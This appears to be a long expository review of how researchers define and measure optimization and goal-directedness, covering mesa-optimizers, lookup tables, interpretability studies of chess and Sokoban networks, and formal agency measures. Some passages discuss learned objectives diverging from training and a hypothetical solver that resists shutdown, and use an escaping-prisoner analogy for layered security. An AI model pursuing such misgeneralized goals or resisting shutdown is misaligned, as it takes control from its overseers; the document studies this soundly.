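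Flint feared that every system would then pass, as happens whenever a tester leaves the candidate goals open. A commenter offered a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe as a counterexample. The rock does nothing, even if someone moves it out of the box, so the only ranking that fits its behavior ranks all states equally. Flint accepted this but still worried about entropy. Isolated systems tend to move up a ranking of states by entropy, so he wanted a measure on which such a flat, undemanding ranking would count for almost nothing.

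### How to measure the size of a target

The same worry arises with target sets. The universe as a whole tends towards maximum entropy, a state in which matter and energy are spread out almost evenly. Flint nevertheless says the universe isn't an optimizing system, or is only an extremely weak one. Nearly all possible arrangements of its contents are already close to maximum entropy, so the target set almost fills the basin.

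The size of the target set relative to the basin depends on how states are counted. For example, a box of 100 gas particles, each in the left or right half, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements. Wherever the particles start, the gas soon has between 40 and 60 of them on the left and stays that way nearly all the time. About 96 per cent of the arrangements are in this target set, so it is only 0.05 bits smaller than the basin. But if an observer records only the number of particles on the left, there are 101 possible states, 21 of them in the target set, which is then 2.3 bits smaller than the basin. One commenter preferred this kind of count because people usually care about such coarse descriptions and not about individual particles.

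Evaporation raises the same difficulty. A commenter pointed out that a bottle cap with water in it will dry out from a wide range of starting conditions. The cap passes if the tester records only how much water it holds, because "dry" is one value out of many, but it fails if the tester counts arrangements of molecules, because the vapour has far more of them than the liquid had. The commenter also noted that ruling out processes that increase entropy would not help, because people and robots increase it whenever they do work. In reply, Flint accepted a similar case. He wrote that a container that evaporated water and condensed it in one place would be an optimizing system, like a ball rolling downhill, with nothing resembling agency.

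Flint insists on describing systems by their physical configurations, which suggests counting every arrangement of atoms. Another commenter showed that almost nothing would then qualify as an optimizing system. Entropy does not fall in a closed system, so the set of arrangements the system ends up in cannot be smaller than the set it started from. Even a mushroom growing from spores in a sealed box moves into a larger set. Flint suggests assuming an outside power source or setting a time limit, but he offers these remedies for a different problem, the eventual decay of every sealed system. A time limit would not make the mushroom qualify. To get sensible results, the tester must count some things, such as the ball's position, and ignore others, such as the heat it leaves in the ground.

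That freedom makes the score easy to inflate. If we attach ten switches to the valley, each of which springs back to "off" a second after being turned on, the basin grows from 100 to 100 × 1,024 configurations while the target set still has one. The score rises from 6.6 to 16.6 bits, although the ball behaves as before. The commenter who described this trick suggested using the simplest adequate description, but expected the result to depend on what each observer considers simple.

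### Attractors and learning

A reviewer of Flint's essay argued that his definition just restates the mathematical notion of an attractor, and that its condition about disturbances is redundant. A system in the basin reaches the target by definition, so it will still reach it after any disturbance that leaves it in the basin. This is correct if the configuration covers everything that can vary, including walls and robots. A tester who records only which cell the ball is in still needs the condition, because a new wall can stop the ball without moving it to another cell. Flint says his concept is very close to that of a system with attractors.

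The reviewer's more serious complaint is that the definition leaves out learning. On this view, an agent is an optimizer that also learns, so it can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that condition, bacteria that spread in a pandemic count as optimizing for infection, and runaway global warming counts as optimizing for heat. A safety researcher who relied on the definition would have to group these with dangerous AI, though they call for very different remedies.

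Flint has a partial answer, since he never claimed to have defined agency. He says that optimizing systems include many things that are not agents, such as trees. When a commenter asked about Ramana Kumar's example of a black hole drawing in a galaxy, Flint replied that it qualifies as an optimizing system and that his definition is therefore not yet a good account of agency.

Some learning also increases robustness. Suppose one robot is told to carry a ball to cell 50, while a second surveys the ground and carries the ball to the lowest cell it finds. If the target is "the ball is in the lowest cell", the second robot is more robust, because only it reaches the target after a landslide moves the lowest point to cell 20. But Flint gives this kind of robustness no special weight, so a very hardy organism that learns nothing could rank above the second robot.

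### Later measures and unsettled cases

Later writers have tried to measure optimization, often starting from Yudkowsky's measure in bits. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott (2023) wanted a score that reflects how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. Achieving the second-best of three outcomes should score higher if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. Such a score needs *utilities*, numbers for how good each outcome is. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so adding 5 to all of them or doubling them all should leave the score unchanged.

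One candidate measures utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculates how much of the total expected by default comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. The score is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share. Suppose three outcomes with utilities 0, 9 and 10 are equally likely if nobody acts. The best accounts for 10/19 of the total, so achieving it scores 0.93 bits. If we add an outcome that has a utility of −1,000 but cannot happen, the other three have utilities of 1,000, 1,009 and 1,010 relative to it. The best now accounts for 1,010/3,019 of the total, so its score rises to 1.58 bits even though nothing that can happen has changed. A second candidate, based on work by John Wentworth, avoids this fault, but multiplying every utility by ten multiplies the differences between its scores by ten. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* leaves the search for a measure open.

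A commenter doubted that optimization needs utilities. On his view, a system optimizes if its state moves up an ordering, and only agents need numbers, because they choose between gambles. Suppose five states are ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best. The ranking alone can't settle whether a 30 per cent chance of B and a 70 per cent chance of D is better than a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of E. With utilities from 0 to 4, both gambles are worth 2.4, but if E's utility is 5, the second is worth 3.0. Gradient descent never faces such a choice, since it only has to find which way is down. On this view, the ball and the tree can count as optimizers without being agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues went on to measure goal-directedness instead, using formal models of decisions, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024).

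*Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* borrows the concept of work from physics, where work is force times distance. It defines distance as the difference in entropy between a system's starting and ending coarse states. For a ball that starts in an unknown cell of the valley and ends in cell 50, the distance is log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. The essay presents its model as incomplete, and the result still depends on how someone divides the possibilities into coarse states.

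None of these proposals has become standard. *Defining optimization*, by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, states that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. Its list of difficult cases still includes the bottle cap, as well as trivial targets chosen to fit whatever a system did. Dovetail would count neither the cap nor a capped bottle sitting still as optimizing. It doesn't consider trivial targets a serious problem, but expects a good definition to explain what is wrong with them.

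Another difficulty comes from *ergodic* systems, which eventually pass through all the states open to them. If random jolts eventually carried the ball into every cell, it would never settle for good, even if it reliably rolled downhill at first. Physical laws are often ergodic, yet people see things optimize every day. Dovetail infers that optimization can be temporary, occurring during only part of a system's history, which fits Flint's suggestion of a time limit.

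Dovetail counts attractors as optimizers, so the ball, the cooling coffee and the metal bar all qualify, along with the tree and the robot. Distinguishing them requires a separate definition of "agent".

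## Testing definitions based on internal search

Flint's definition puts a ball in a valley in the same class as a route planner, since both reach a target. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues proposed a structural definition that separates the two. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches through a set of options, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents.

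The route planner counts as an optimizer because it compares routes. The ball, the bottle cap and the liver don't count, because they compare nothing. Hubinger and colleagues, like Filan, say the optimizer was the cap's designer, who searched through possible tools for one that would hold water in. The definition also classifies Filan's Go player correctly, since he compares moves whether or not a master is standing behind him.

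Hubinger and colleagues had neural networks in mind. Training a network is itself a search, in which a program adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve a score. The finished network may only apply rules of thumb, or it may carry out its own search. If it searches, they call it a *mesa-optimizer*, using *mesa* as the opposite of *meta*. An agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to seek red things instead, and then walk past a blue door to reach a red chair. The definition seems to give engineers a way to catch this in advance, by finding the search inside the network and reading off its objective.

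But applying the wording still requires judgement. A network that labels photographs typically computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. With 1,000 labels, it picks the best of 1,000 options, yet Hubinger and colleagues say that such networks are not, in general, optimizers. To reach the same conclusion, the tester has to treat a label's score as only an estimate of how well the label fits the photograph, and not as a measure of how much good it would do to output that label. The UCB algorithm meets the definition under this interpretation because its totals measure how worthwhile it is to play each slot machine.

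### Human beings and the key-seeking network

Hubinger and colleagues use humans as their example of mesa-optimizers. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, but it produced brains that search for ways to get other things, so people can decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues describe plants as only carrying out heuristics that evolution selected.

In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett (2019) argues that people don't meet the definition either. He thinks that a brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives before acting, so heuristics have already ruled out most options before any comparison starts. He also sees little reason to believe that the brain compares even those few against an explicit objective. If he is right, the definition excludes people, even though they are its main example.

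One commenter replied that the brain's objective might be stored in the connections of some network of neurons, and asked why that shouldn't count as explicit. Barnett answered that information is explicit only if someone could extract it easily. By that standard, a better brain scanner could make people count as optimizers even if their brains stayed the same, which is a problem for a definition based on internal structure.

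Other commenters pointed out that people do sometimes search explicitly, for instance when they plan a terrorist attack or try to get out of debt. One of them imagined three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Carol never plans to escape, though she would walk out an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day, but spends half an hour watching the guards and another half hour planning his escape. If the prison has five layers of security that each work 90 per cent of the time, the chance that all five fail by chance for Carol is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Bob will look for a way to make all five fail at once, so the prison architect should worry about him nearly as much as about Alice.

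This is a good reply to the claim that people are not mesa-optimizers, as long as the definition requires some search but not constant search. But it doesn't show that the engineers' procedure would work. Another commenter noted that a tool for finding an objective in a network's weights might not work on a system like Bob, who has no single objective that explains most of what he does.

Barnett's other case is a small network trained to move around a maze of chests and keys. Suppose that it earns reward only by opening chests, each of which uses up a key, and that the training mazes have ten chests and two keys. Going to the nearest key is then a good way to earn reward, so the network learns to follow the wall until it sees a key and then head for it. In a new maze with two chests and ten keys, it may keep collecting keys long after it has enough. The network is pursuing the wrong target,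 but it doesn't search in the sense of comparing plans.

A planner that compared routes to the nearest key could walk the same path. The definition would include the planner and exclude the network, although both go wrong in the same way. For a reviewer looking for systems that will pursue the wrong target, the network is a false negative. Hubinger and colleagues partly anticipated this. They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but say in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. In the discussion of Barnett's essay, one of the paper's coauthors was willing to give up the claim that agents are best described as optimizers, and wanted to keep only the claim that a system's goals can differ from the standard by which training selected it.

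### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) argues that people use "optimizer" for two kinds of process. A *selection* process can try any option, see how good it is and try another, and only its final choice matters. A *control* process acts in the world and gets only one path through it, so every action counts. For example, a thief who has stolen a bicycle lock can open it without any skill by trying all 1,000 combinations. If a wrong guess set off an alarm, the thief would have to work out the combination beforehand.

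Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers selection but excludes control that involves no selection. Demski's clearest case of control is a heat-seeking missile. It may track its target and calculate how to steer toward it, but it probably does this with fixed formulas, without comparing alternative flight paths. A plant also achieves complicated things in a complicated environment without comparing plans. Demski thinks it reasonable to exclude bottle caps when looking for dangerous objectives, but notes that the same rule excludes the missile and the plant, which are much more capable.

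Selection is also easier to measure. Yudkowsky's score in bits is calculated over a set of possible outcomes, and for a selection process that set is the options it can try. The missile makes only one flight, so an observer has to imagine other possible flights and decide how likely each was.

Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program gets only one chance at each move, which is control, but it usually chooses the move by comparing many continuations within a model of the game, which is selection. The chosen move is then tested by the opponent's replies in the real game. Demski considers such a program clearly agent-like but suspects that systems become agent-like before this stage. He doesn't want to reserve "optimization" for either process, and suggests that the distinction may apply more to ways of analysing a system than to systems themselves.

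The split also shows why search alone is a poor sign of danger. *Two senses of “optimizer”* compares a computer that solves very large linear programs (problems such as finding the most profitable mix of products from limited materials) with one that solves them and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The ordinary solver may be better at the task, but it only selects among solutions and does nothing to control what happens to the computer it runs on. If it finds its answers by search, it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, so a reviewer who used that definition to find systems that resist shutdown would wrongly flag it. A solver that calculates the answer directly, without comparing candidates, would not meet the definition.

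### The giant lookup table

A system could also behave like a planner in every respect without planning. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a vast store of sensible conversations written in advance. Its replies are as good as an intelligent person's, but Block denied that it was intelligent, because the people who wrote the conversations had done all the thinking.

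A lookup table can also reproduce a planner's actions. Suppose a robot makes 20 yes-or-no observations and then chooses one of four doors. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of observations. An engineer can run a good planner on every sequence, record the door it picks, and build a second robot that only looks up the recorded door. Each entry needs 2 bits, so the table takes up about 260 kilobytes, less than many photographs.

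Given the same observation, the two robots always choose the same door. A definition based only on their choices must therefore classify them the same way, whereas Hubinger and colleagues' definition includes the planner and excludes the table. Their definition is better for identifying where the planning happens, since the table relates to the planner much as the bottle cap relates to its designer. The difference doesn't matter for predicting what the robot will do to the people behind the doors.

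The difference between the planner and the table matters if the robot leaves the setting the engineer made the table for. Given a 21st observation, the planner can use the new information, but the table has no row for it. The Dovetail group's wiki page *Behavior versus structure* gives this kind of reason for caring about structure. Agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not carry over to others, but the page claims that agent-like structure produces agent-like behaviour generally.

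### The agent structure problem

With 40 observations, the lookup table needs about a trillion rows, and with 300 it needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A planner for 300 observations might still fit in a short program. This suggests that a system of feasible size that behaves well in a complicated world may have to work something like an agent inside.

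The general idea is that a system that behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one. Dovetail's page *Agent structure problem* describes this as a conjecture that nobody has yet formalized. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Alex Altair and colleagues asked under which conditions the behaviour implies the structure. A limit on size is a natural condition to try because it rules out the largest lookup tables.

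The cases above show that this condition needs careful wording. The 260-kilobyte table would pass any fixed limit large enough to admit a modern neural network, so the limit has to be tight relative to the number of situations the system faces. Barnett's key-seeking network is also small, and it does well in its training mazes without planning. To exclude it, the conjecture would have to require good behaviour across a much wider range of mazes, including those with too many keys. Even then, a small system might manage with clever heuristics, and a proof would have to settle whether it could.

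In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth (2022) offered a bounty for progress on a version of the question. He wrote that a disproof should argue that nothing basically like the claim is true, because a single counterexample might only show that he had described the problem badly. He also expected some counterexamples to depend on conditions too special to arise by chance in a large system. This standard is fair for a conjecture that nobody has stated precisely, but it also allows supporters to reword the conjecture after each counterexample.

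A proof that an intuitive standard of robust behaviour requires one particular structure would help in choosing a definition of "agent". Altair and colleagues compare this to Shannon's derivation of his measure of information from a few intuitive axioms, which gave people a strong reason to adopt the measure. The proof would give a similar reason to define "agent" by that structure.

### Looking for search inside game-playing networks

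Researchers can inspect trained networks for internal search. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a human-written search program, so the whole engine clearly meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition. It is harder to tell whether the network alone does. The network can choose a strong move in a single evaluation of the board, and its 109 million parameters are far too few to store a move for every legal position. It might rely on heuristics or have learned to look ahead.

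Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested the network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly so that a different move was best. They then ran the network on the original board, but replaced its internal activity for one square with the activity from the altered board. If this disrupted the network's choice of move, the replaced activity had held information necessary for that choice.

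The square where the third move would land (the player's second move, after the opponent's reply) was unusually important. Replacing the network's activity at that square in a middle layer lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The same replacement at the most important of the 61 squares not directly involved would reduce it only to about 37 per cent. A simple *probe*, a small model trained to read information out of a network's activity, could also identify the third move with 92 per cent accuracy.

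The network looks ahead, but search requires comparing several lines of play, and Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether it does this. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers alternative sequences and can process information up to seven moves ahead, though how it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. This brings the network closer to meeting the definition, but a tester would still need to find the objective it uses to rank the sequences.

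There is more evidence from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in simulator. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

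Bush and colleagues used probes to read, for each square, the network's prediction of which way it would push a box off that square. Together these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the network replaced some that led nowhere. To test whether the routes guided its play, they built 200 levels with a short and a long way to push a box, then altered the network's activity to mark the short way as unused. The network solved the level by the long way in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts, depending on the layer they altered, compared with 4 to 32 per cent after random alterations of similar size. The evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a better route replaces a bad one.

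Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a network of this type sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network plans. It stores its routes in 59 *path channels*, which are grids with one number for each square. Erasing what these channels stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Doing so for 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3 per cent.

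The network extends each route square by square. When a route hits a wall, negative numbers spread back along the route and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a real mesa-optimizer, and compare the numbers in the path channels to a learned measure of value.

Whether they are right depends on what counts as "explicitly represented". Training penalized every step, so the network learned to prefer short routes, but its path channels do not record a route's length. The network usually picks a short route because that route connects the box to the target before a longer one can. The path channels show the goal of getting boxes onto targets, but an engineer who read the objective from them would miss the preference for short routes, which exists only in the timing of the process.

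Finding the search may not be enough to predict behaviour either. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move that Leela's network favoured at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network found the correct move in an intermediate layer but then chose another, compared with 23,601 that it solved. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found also worked in these failures. In 68 per cent of them, the network replaced the winning move, often a sacrifice, with a quiet one.

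Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela's network had learned a preference for safe play. When they altered a late layer to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on its choice of move, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. The search that generates Leela's training targets would have put 93 per cent of its weight on the correct moves, so the training method did not cause the errors.

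These failures count against Dovetail's claim that agent-like structure produces agent-like behaviour generally, though not decisively, since look-ahead is only one part of an agent. They are a more direct problem for anyone who screens networks by looking for search, because an engineer who correctly identified Leela's look-ahead and predicted its moves from that alone would have been wrong about all 8,648 positions.

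## Testing formal measures of goal-directedness

Even when engineers can't predict a network's behaviour from its internal search, they can still measure the behaviour. Three proposals do this with formulas inspired by Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having goals if doing so helps an observer predict it. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) wanted to distinguish falling stones from game-playing programs. Kenton and colleagues wanted to exclude things that do well by accident, and MacDermott and colleagues wanted to distinguish a fairly determined mouse from a very determined one.

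### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare two hypotheses about a system. If it is a *device*, it follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs. If it is an agent, it picks the outputs that best serve some goal, apart from mistakes. The observer gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2 at the start and updates by Bayes' theorem:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

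Each probability on the right is a weighted average, either over the goals the agent might have or over the rules the device might follow.

The motivating cases come from Dennett. Someone could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but this doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola, which Newton's laws predict. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, used without the program's search, is at the other extreme. It only reacts to the board, but a mechanical description would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. Orseau and colleagues therefore treat it as a good candidate for the intentional stance, whether or not it searches internally.

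They tried the formula on a triangle that moves around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis covers rules that choose each step from the previous step and whatever is in the next square. The agent hypothesis covers four goals, one per balloon. The table gives −ln P(behaviour) under each hypothesis, in *nats*, which are like bits but use logarithms to base e. A lower number means a better explanation, and each nat of difference multiplies the odds in favour of the better hypothesis by about 2.7.

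| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Changes balloons midway, if agents may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Changes balloons midway, if they may not | 64.5 | 92.1 | device |
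| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

The verdicts on the first three paths look right, but the numbers don't measure how goal-directed the triangle is. The roundabout path favours the agent hypothesis by 11.5 nats, or odds of about 98,000 to 1, while the straight path favours it by 6.9 nats, or about 940 to 1. The roundabout path is longer and its balloon is harder to reach, so it provides more evidence despite the detours.

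The other verdicts depend on which hypotheses the observer allowed. A triangle that switches balloons counts as an agent only if agents are allowed to change goals. Random movement fits neither the agent nor the device hypothesis well, but the formula gives a 92 per cent probability that it is a device because there is no third option. Orseau and colleagues also describe a triangle that follows the walls. They say the rule "turn when there is a wall ahead" explains its movement better than a desire to avoid walls. However, avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so the calculation did not test that explanation.

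For systems outside the maze, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving shorter descriptions a higher prior probability. But any agent can be rewritten as a device that contains a planner and a goal, so the agent description can be shorter than the device description by at most the length of the planner. Penalizing computing time as well would remove this limit, but then nearly everything might look like an agent, because the agent hypothesis isn't penalized for the time spent planning. To get sensible results, they double the penalty for the length of a goal. They left it to others to test how well the results match human judgement.

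### The single choice and the rock

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. The first is that a system with very few possible behaviours can already be described so briefly that naming its goal can't shorten the description.

For example, suppose the cheese is always on the right and a mouse goes right ten times in a row. The device hypothesis is that the mouse goes right with some fixed but unknown probability. The agent hypothesis is that it goes towards the cheese with some fixed but unknown probability. If all values of these probabilities are equally likely beforehand, both hypotheses give the ten choices a probability of 1/11. The probability that the mouse is an agent therefore stays at 0.5, even after a thousand such choices.

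The second objection is that the formula uses only what a system actually does, so it may count the rock that happens to fit a pipe as an agent. Suppose the rock could have had any of 1,000 diameters, only one of which seals the pipe, and the observer treats the diameter as the rock's output. A device hypothesis under which all diameters are equally likely gives the actual one a probability of 1/1,000. If sealing the pipe is one of 100 equally likely goals, and no other goal favours this diameter, the agent hypothesis gives it a probability of 1/100. The formula then gives the rock a probability of 10/11, or 0.91, of being an agent. If the observer instead treated the rock's movements as its output, "it stays put" would explain them perfectly well, so the objection depends on the choice of variables.

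### Systems that adapt

Kenton and colleagues avoid both problems by changing the world and checking whether the system responds. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its way of choosing if its actions affected the world differently. This definition can be applied even to a single choice between two squares.

In the example of the mouse on ice, let p be the probability that the mouse ends up where it chose to go (0.75) and q the probability that the cheese is on the right (0.9). Going right then gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), or 0.70. Changing q to 0.1 lowers this to 0.30, so the mouse should go left. Changing p to 0.25 instead has the same effect, because the floor then usually carries the mouse the opposite way and it should aim left to end up on the right. If both change, going right is best again.

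The test has three parts:

1. Change p or q, give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and see whether it chooses differently.
2. Make its choice irrelevant, for instance by fixing it in the middle square, and check that it stops adapting. This shows that it was adapting because of what its choice achieved.
3. To find out what it is after, break the link between its position and the cheese. If the mouse then ignores changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

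The second part excludes a toy with a smell sensor that always turns towards the cheese. The toy responds when the cheese moves, but it would also respond if it were glued to the floor. But a live mouse might do the same out of habit, and it would then be a false negative.

The rock and the bottle cap fail the first part of the test because neither adapts. Filan's Go player passes the test whether or not Shin Jinseo is behind him, since he would play differently if he learned that the rules had changed. The test also gives the right verdict on the woman who destroys paintings by pressing a button, because it requires her to know about each change, and she would stop pressing the button once she knew what it did. For thermostats and networks that have finished training, the verdict depends on whether the tester includes the process that produced them.

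The definition can also correct mistakes in the analysis of AI systems. In a common training method, a *critic* estimates how much reward each action would bring, and an *actor* picks the action with the highest estimate. An analyst who models only the critic as an agent could conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world, since the critic's only objective is accurate estimates. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies the actor as an agent too, and shows that the two together are trying to influence the world. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its notion of functional agency on their definition.

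Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents, with no false positives, under five assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to every change, which would be false of most real mice. They also describe two cases that violate another assumption. The procedure merges a person and a robot assistant into one agent when they share exactly the same goal, and it misses an agent whose choices affect its own utility only through the way another agent responds to its policy.

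MacDermott and colleagues also object that the procedure needs separate variables for events, such as where the mouse goes, and for the *mechanisms* behind them, such as how slippery the ice is. The same system can be drawn with or without the mechanisms, and the procedure finds an agent only when they are included. Ryan Carey, a researcher on causal models of agents, wrote in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary of their work that the idea works well when the variables divide neatly into these two kinds. The procedure also gives only a yes-or-no verdict, so it can't rank a mouse that usually goes to the cheese below one that always does.

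### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1.

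The observer first needs a prediction of what a cheese-seeking mouse would do. MacDermott and colleagues don't assume that it would always succeed. For each level of success, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. This gives the rule

P(action) = e^(β × utility of action) / sum of e^(β × utility) over all actions

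where β is how strongly utility affects the choice. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always goes to the cheese. The best prediction for this mouse has β = ln 2, or about 0.69, because the rule then gives e^β = 2 for approaching and e^(−β) = 1/2 for avoiding, and 2/(2 + 1/2) = 0.8.

The observer then scores the predictions by the average logarithm of the probability they gave to what the mouse actually did:

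- assuming the goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- guessing at random: ln 0.5 = −0.69

The difference is 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best prediction is certain and correct, so it scores ln 1 = 0, and the difference is 0.69 nats. The measure therefore ranks the two mice correctly, and it gives 0 for a mouse that wanders at random.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because a large negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely the mouse's results are to be accidental, and always missing the cheese by chance is as unlikely as always getting it. They note that anyone who objects can give negative scores to systems that do worse than random. A safety reviewer would probably want to do this, since a program that reliably prevents an outcome calls for a different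 response from one that reliably causes it.

### Proving properties instead of matching cases

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that their measure has three properties that they think any such measure should have.

First, adding a constant to every utility or multiplying them all by the same non-zero number doesn't change the score. If getting the cheese is worth +2 and missing it −2, instead of +1 and −1, the best β is half as large and the prediction is the same. Proposals for measuring optimization in terms of utilities had trouble with this requirement. Fixing β at 1 in the rule above has the same trouble, since doubling the utilities would then make a mouse that always gets the cheese look more goal-directed.

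Second, the score is 0 for random behaviour and can't exceed the sum of the natural logarithms of the number of options at each decision. A system reaches this maximum if it follows the unique best policy or the unique worst one. For ten choices between two options, the maximum is 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9 nats.

Third, the score is 0 for any goal that the system cannot affect.

A test case shows how a measure treats one system, whereas a proof covers every system the model can represent, including those nobody has thought of. A measure that passes on ten mice may fail on the eleventh, but a proof shows that this measure never depends on the units of utility.

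The choice of properties still rests on judgement. The first has good independent support because utilities have no natural zero or unit. The second is more like a statement of the result we expect in two large classes of cases. Many different measures also satisfy all three. For example, squaring the score and dividing by its maximum would preserve the properties but give the 80 per cent mouse 0.05 nats instead of 0.19. Shannon's axioms are more restrictive, since they determine his measure of information up to the choice of unit.

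Rajcic and Søgaard look for counterexamples where behaviour makes no difference to whether the goal is achieved. If there is no cheese in the maze, they argue, wandering is as good a way to get cheese as any other, so random behaviour is indistinguishable from optimal behaviour. They say the same of a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, and of a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. They accept that the third property may handle the stone case, but think that whether it handles the black hole case depends on what "affect" means.

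The formula itself gives a score of 0 in all three cases. The stone has one option, so its maximum score is ln 1 = 0. Without cheese, or with a black hole that is equally good or bad from either side, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random of these policies chooses each option with equal probability, so assuming the goal predicts behaviour no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. But this seems right, since no behaviour could be evidence of wanting something that it cannot influence.

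### Accidentally perfect behaviour

The second property guarantees a more serious false positive. If only one policy is optimal, it gets the maximum score regardless of how it arose. Suppose we treat the rock's diameter as a choice among 1,000 sizes, only one of which seals the pipe. The rock then scores ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. MacDermott and colleagues' measure therefore counts the rock as goal-directed, although Kenton and colleagues had excluded it.

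The wind-up mouse that always goes right shows how the score depends on the surroundings. When the cheese is equally often on either side, the toy reaches it half the time and scores 0. When the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, the toy scores 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.69, or 0.37 nats, which is higher than the score of the live mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time. When the cheese is always on the right, the toy scores the maximum of 0.69.

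MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour only under the observed conditions. They suggest also applying it after changing those conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, but leave this for later work. The result would depend on whether the tester scores the different conditions separately or together. Suppose a tester runs the toy with the cheese usually on the right, and then with the cheese usually on the left. If the tester scores the runs separately, the toy gets 0.37 both times, because it avoids the cheese in the second run as reliably as it approached it in the first. If the tester scores them together, the toy gets 0, because it approaches the cheese half the time overall. A mouse that always finds the cheese gets 0.69 either way.

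Limited observation also makes it hard to tell similar goals apart. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best way to cross a small grid beside a cliff, first with one goal square and then with up to four. The score for the assigned goal fell from 37.8 with one square to 18.9 with four, because a larger goal is easier to reach by accident. Scores from another version of the measure, which looks for the goal that best predicts the behaviour, stayed between 32 and 36. The best route always led to the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted it better than the assigned goal did. A walker with the wider goal would head for the other squares if the nearest ones were blocked, but the original behaviour doesn't show this.

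Rajcic and Søgaard see this as a general problem, since a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They don't think looking inside the system solves it. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence against looking inside, because raw weights are hard to interpret and other researchers have read planned routes from the activity of networks that play Sokoban.

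### Ability and willingness

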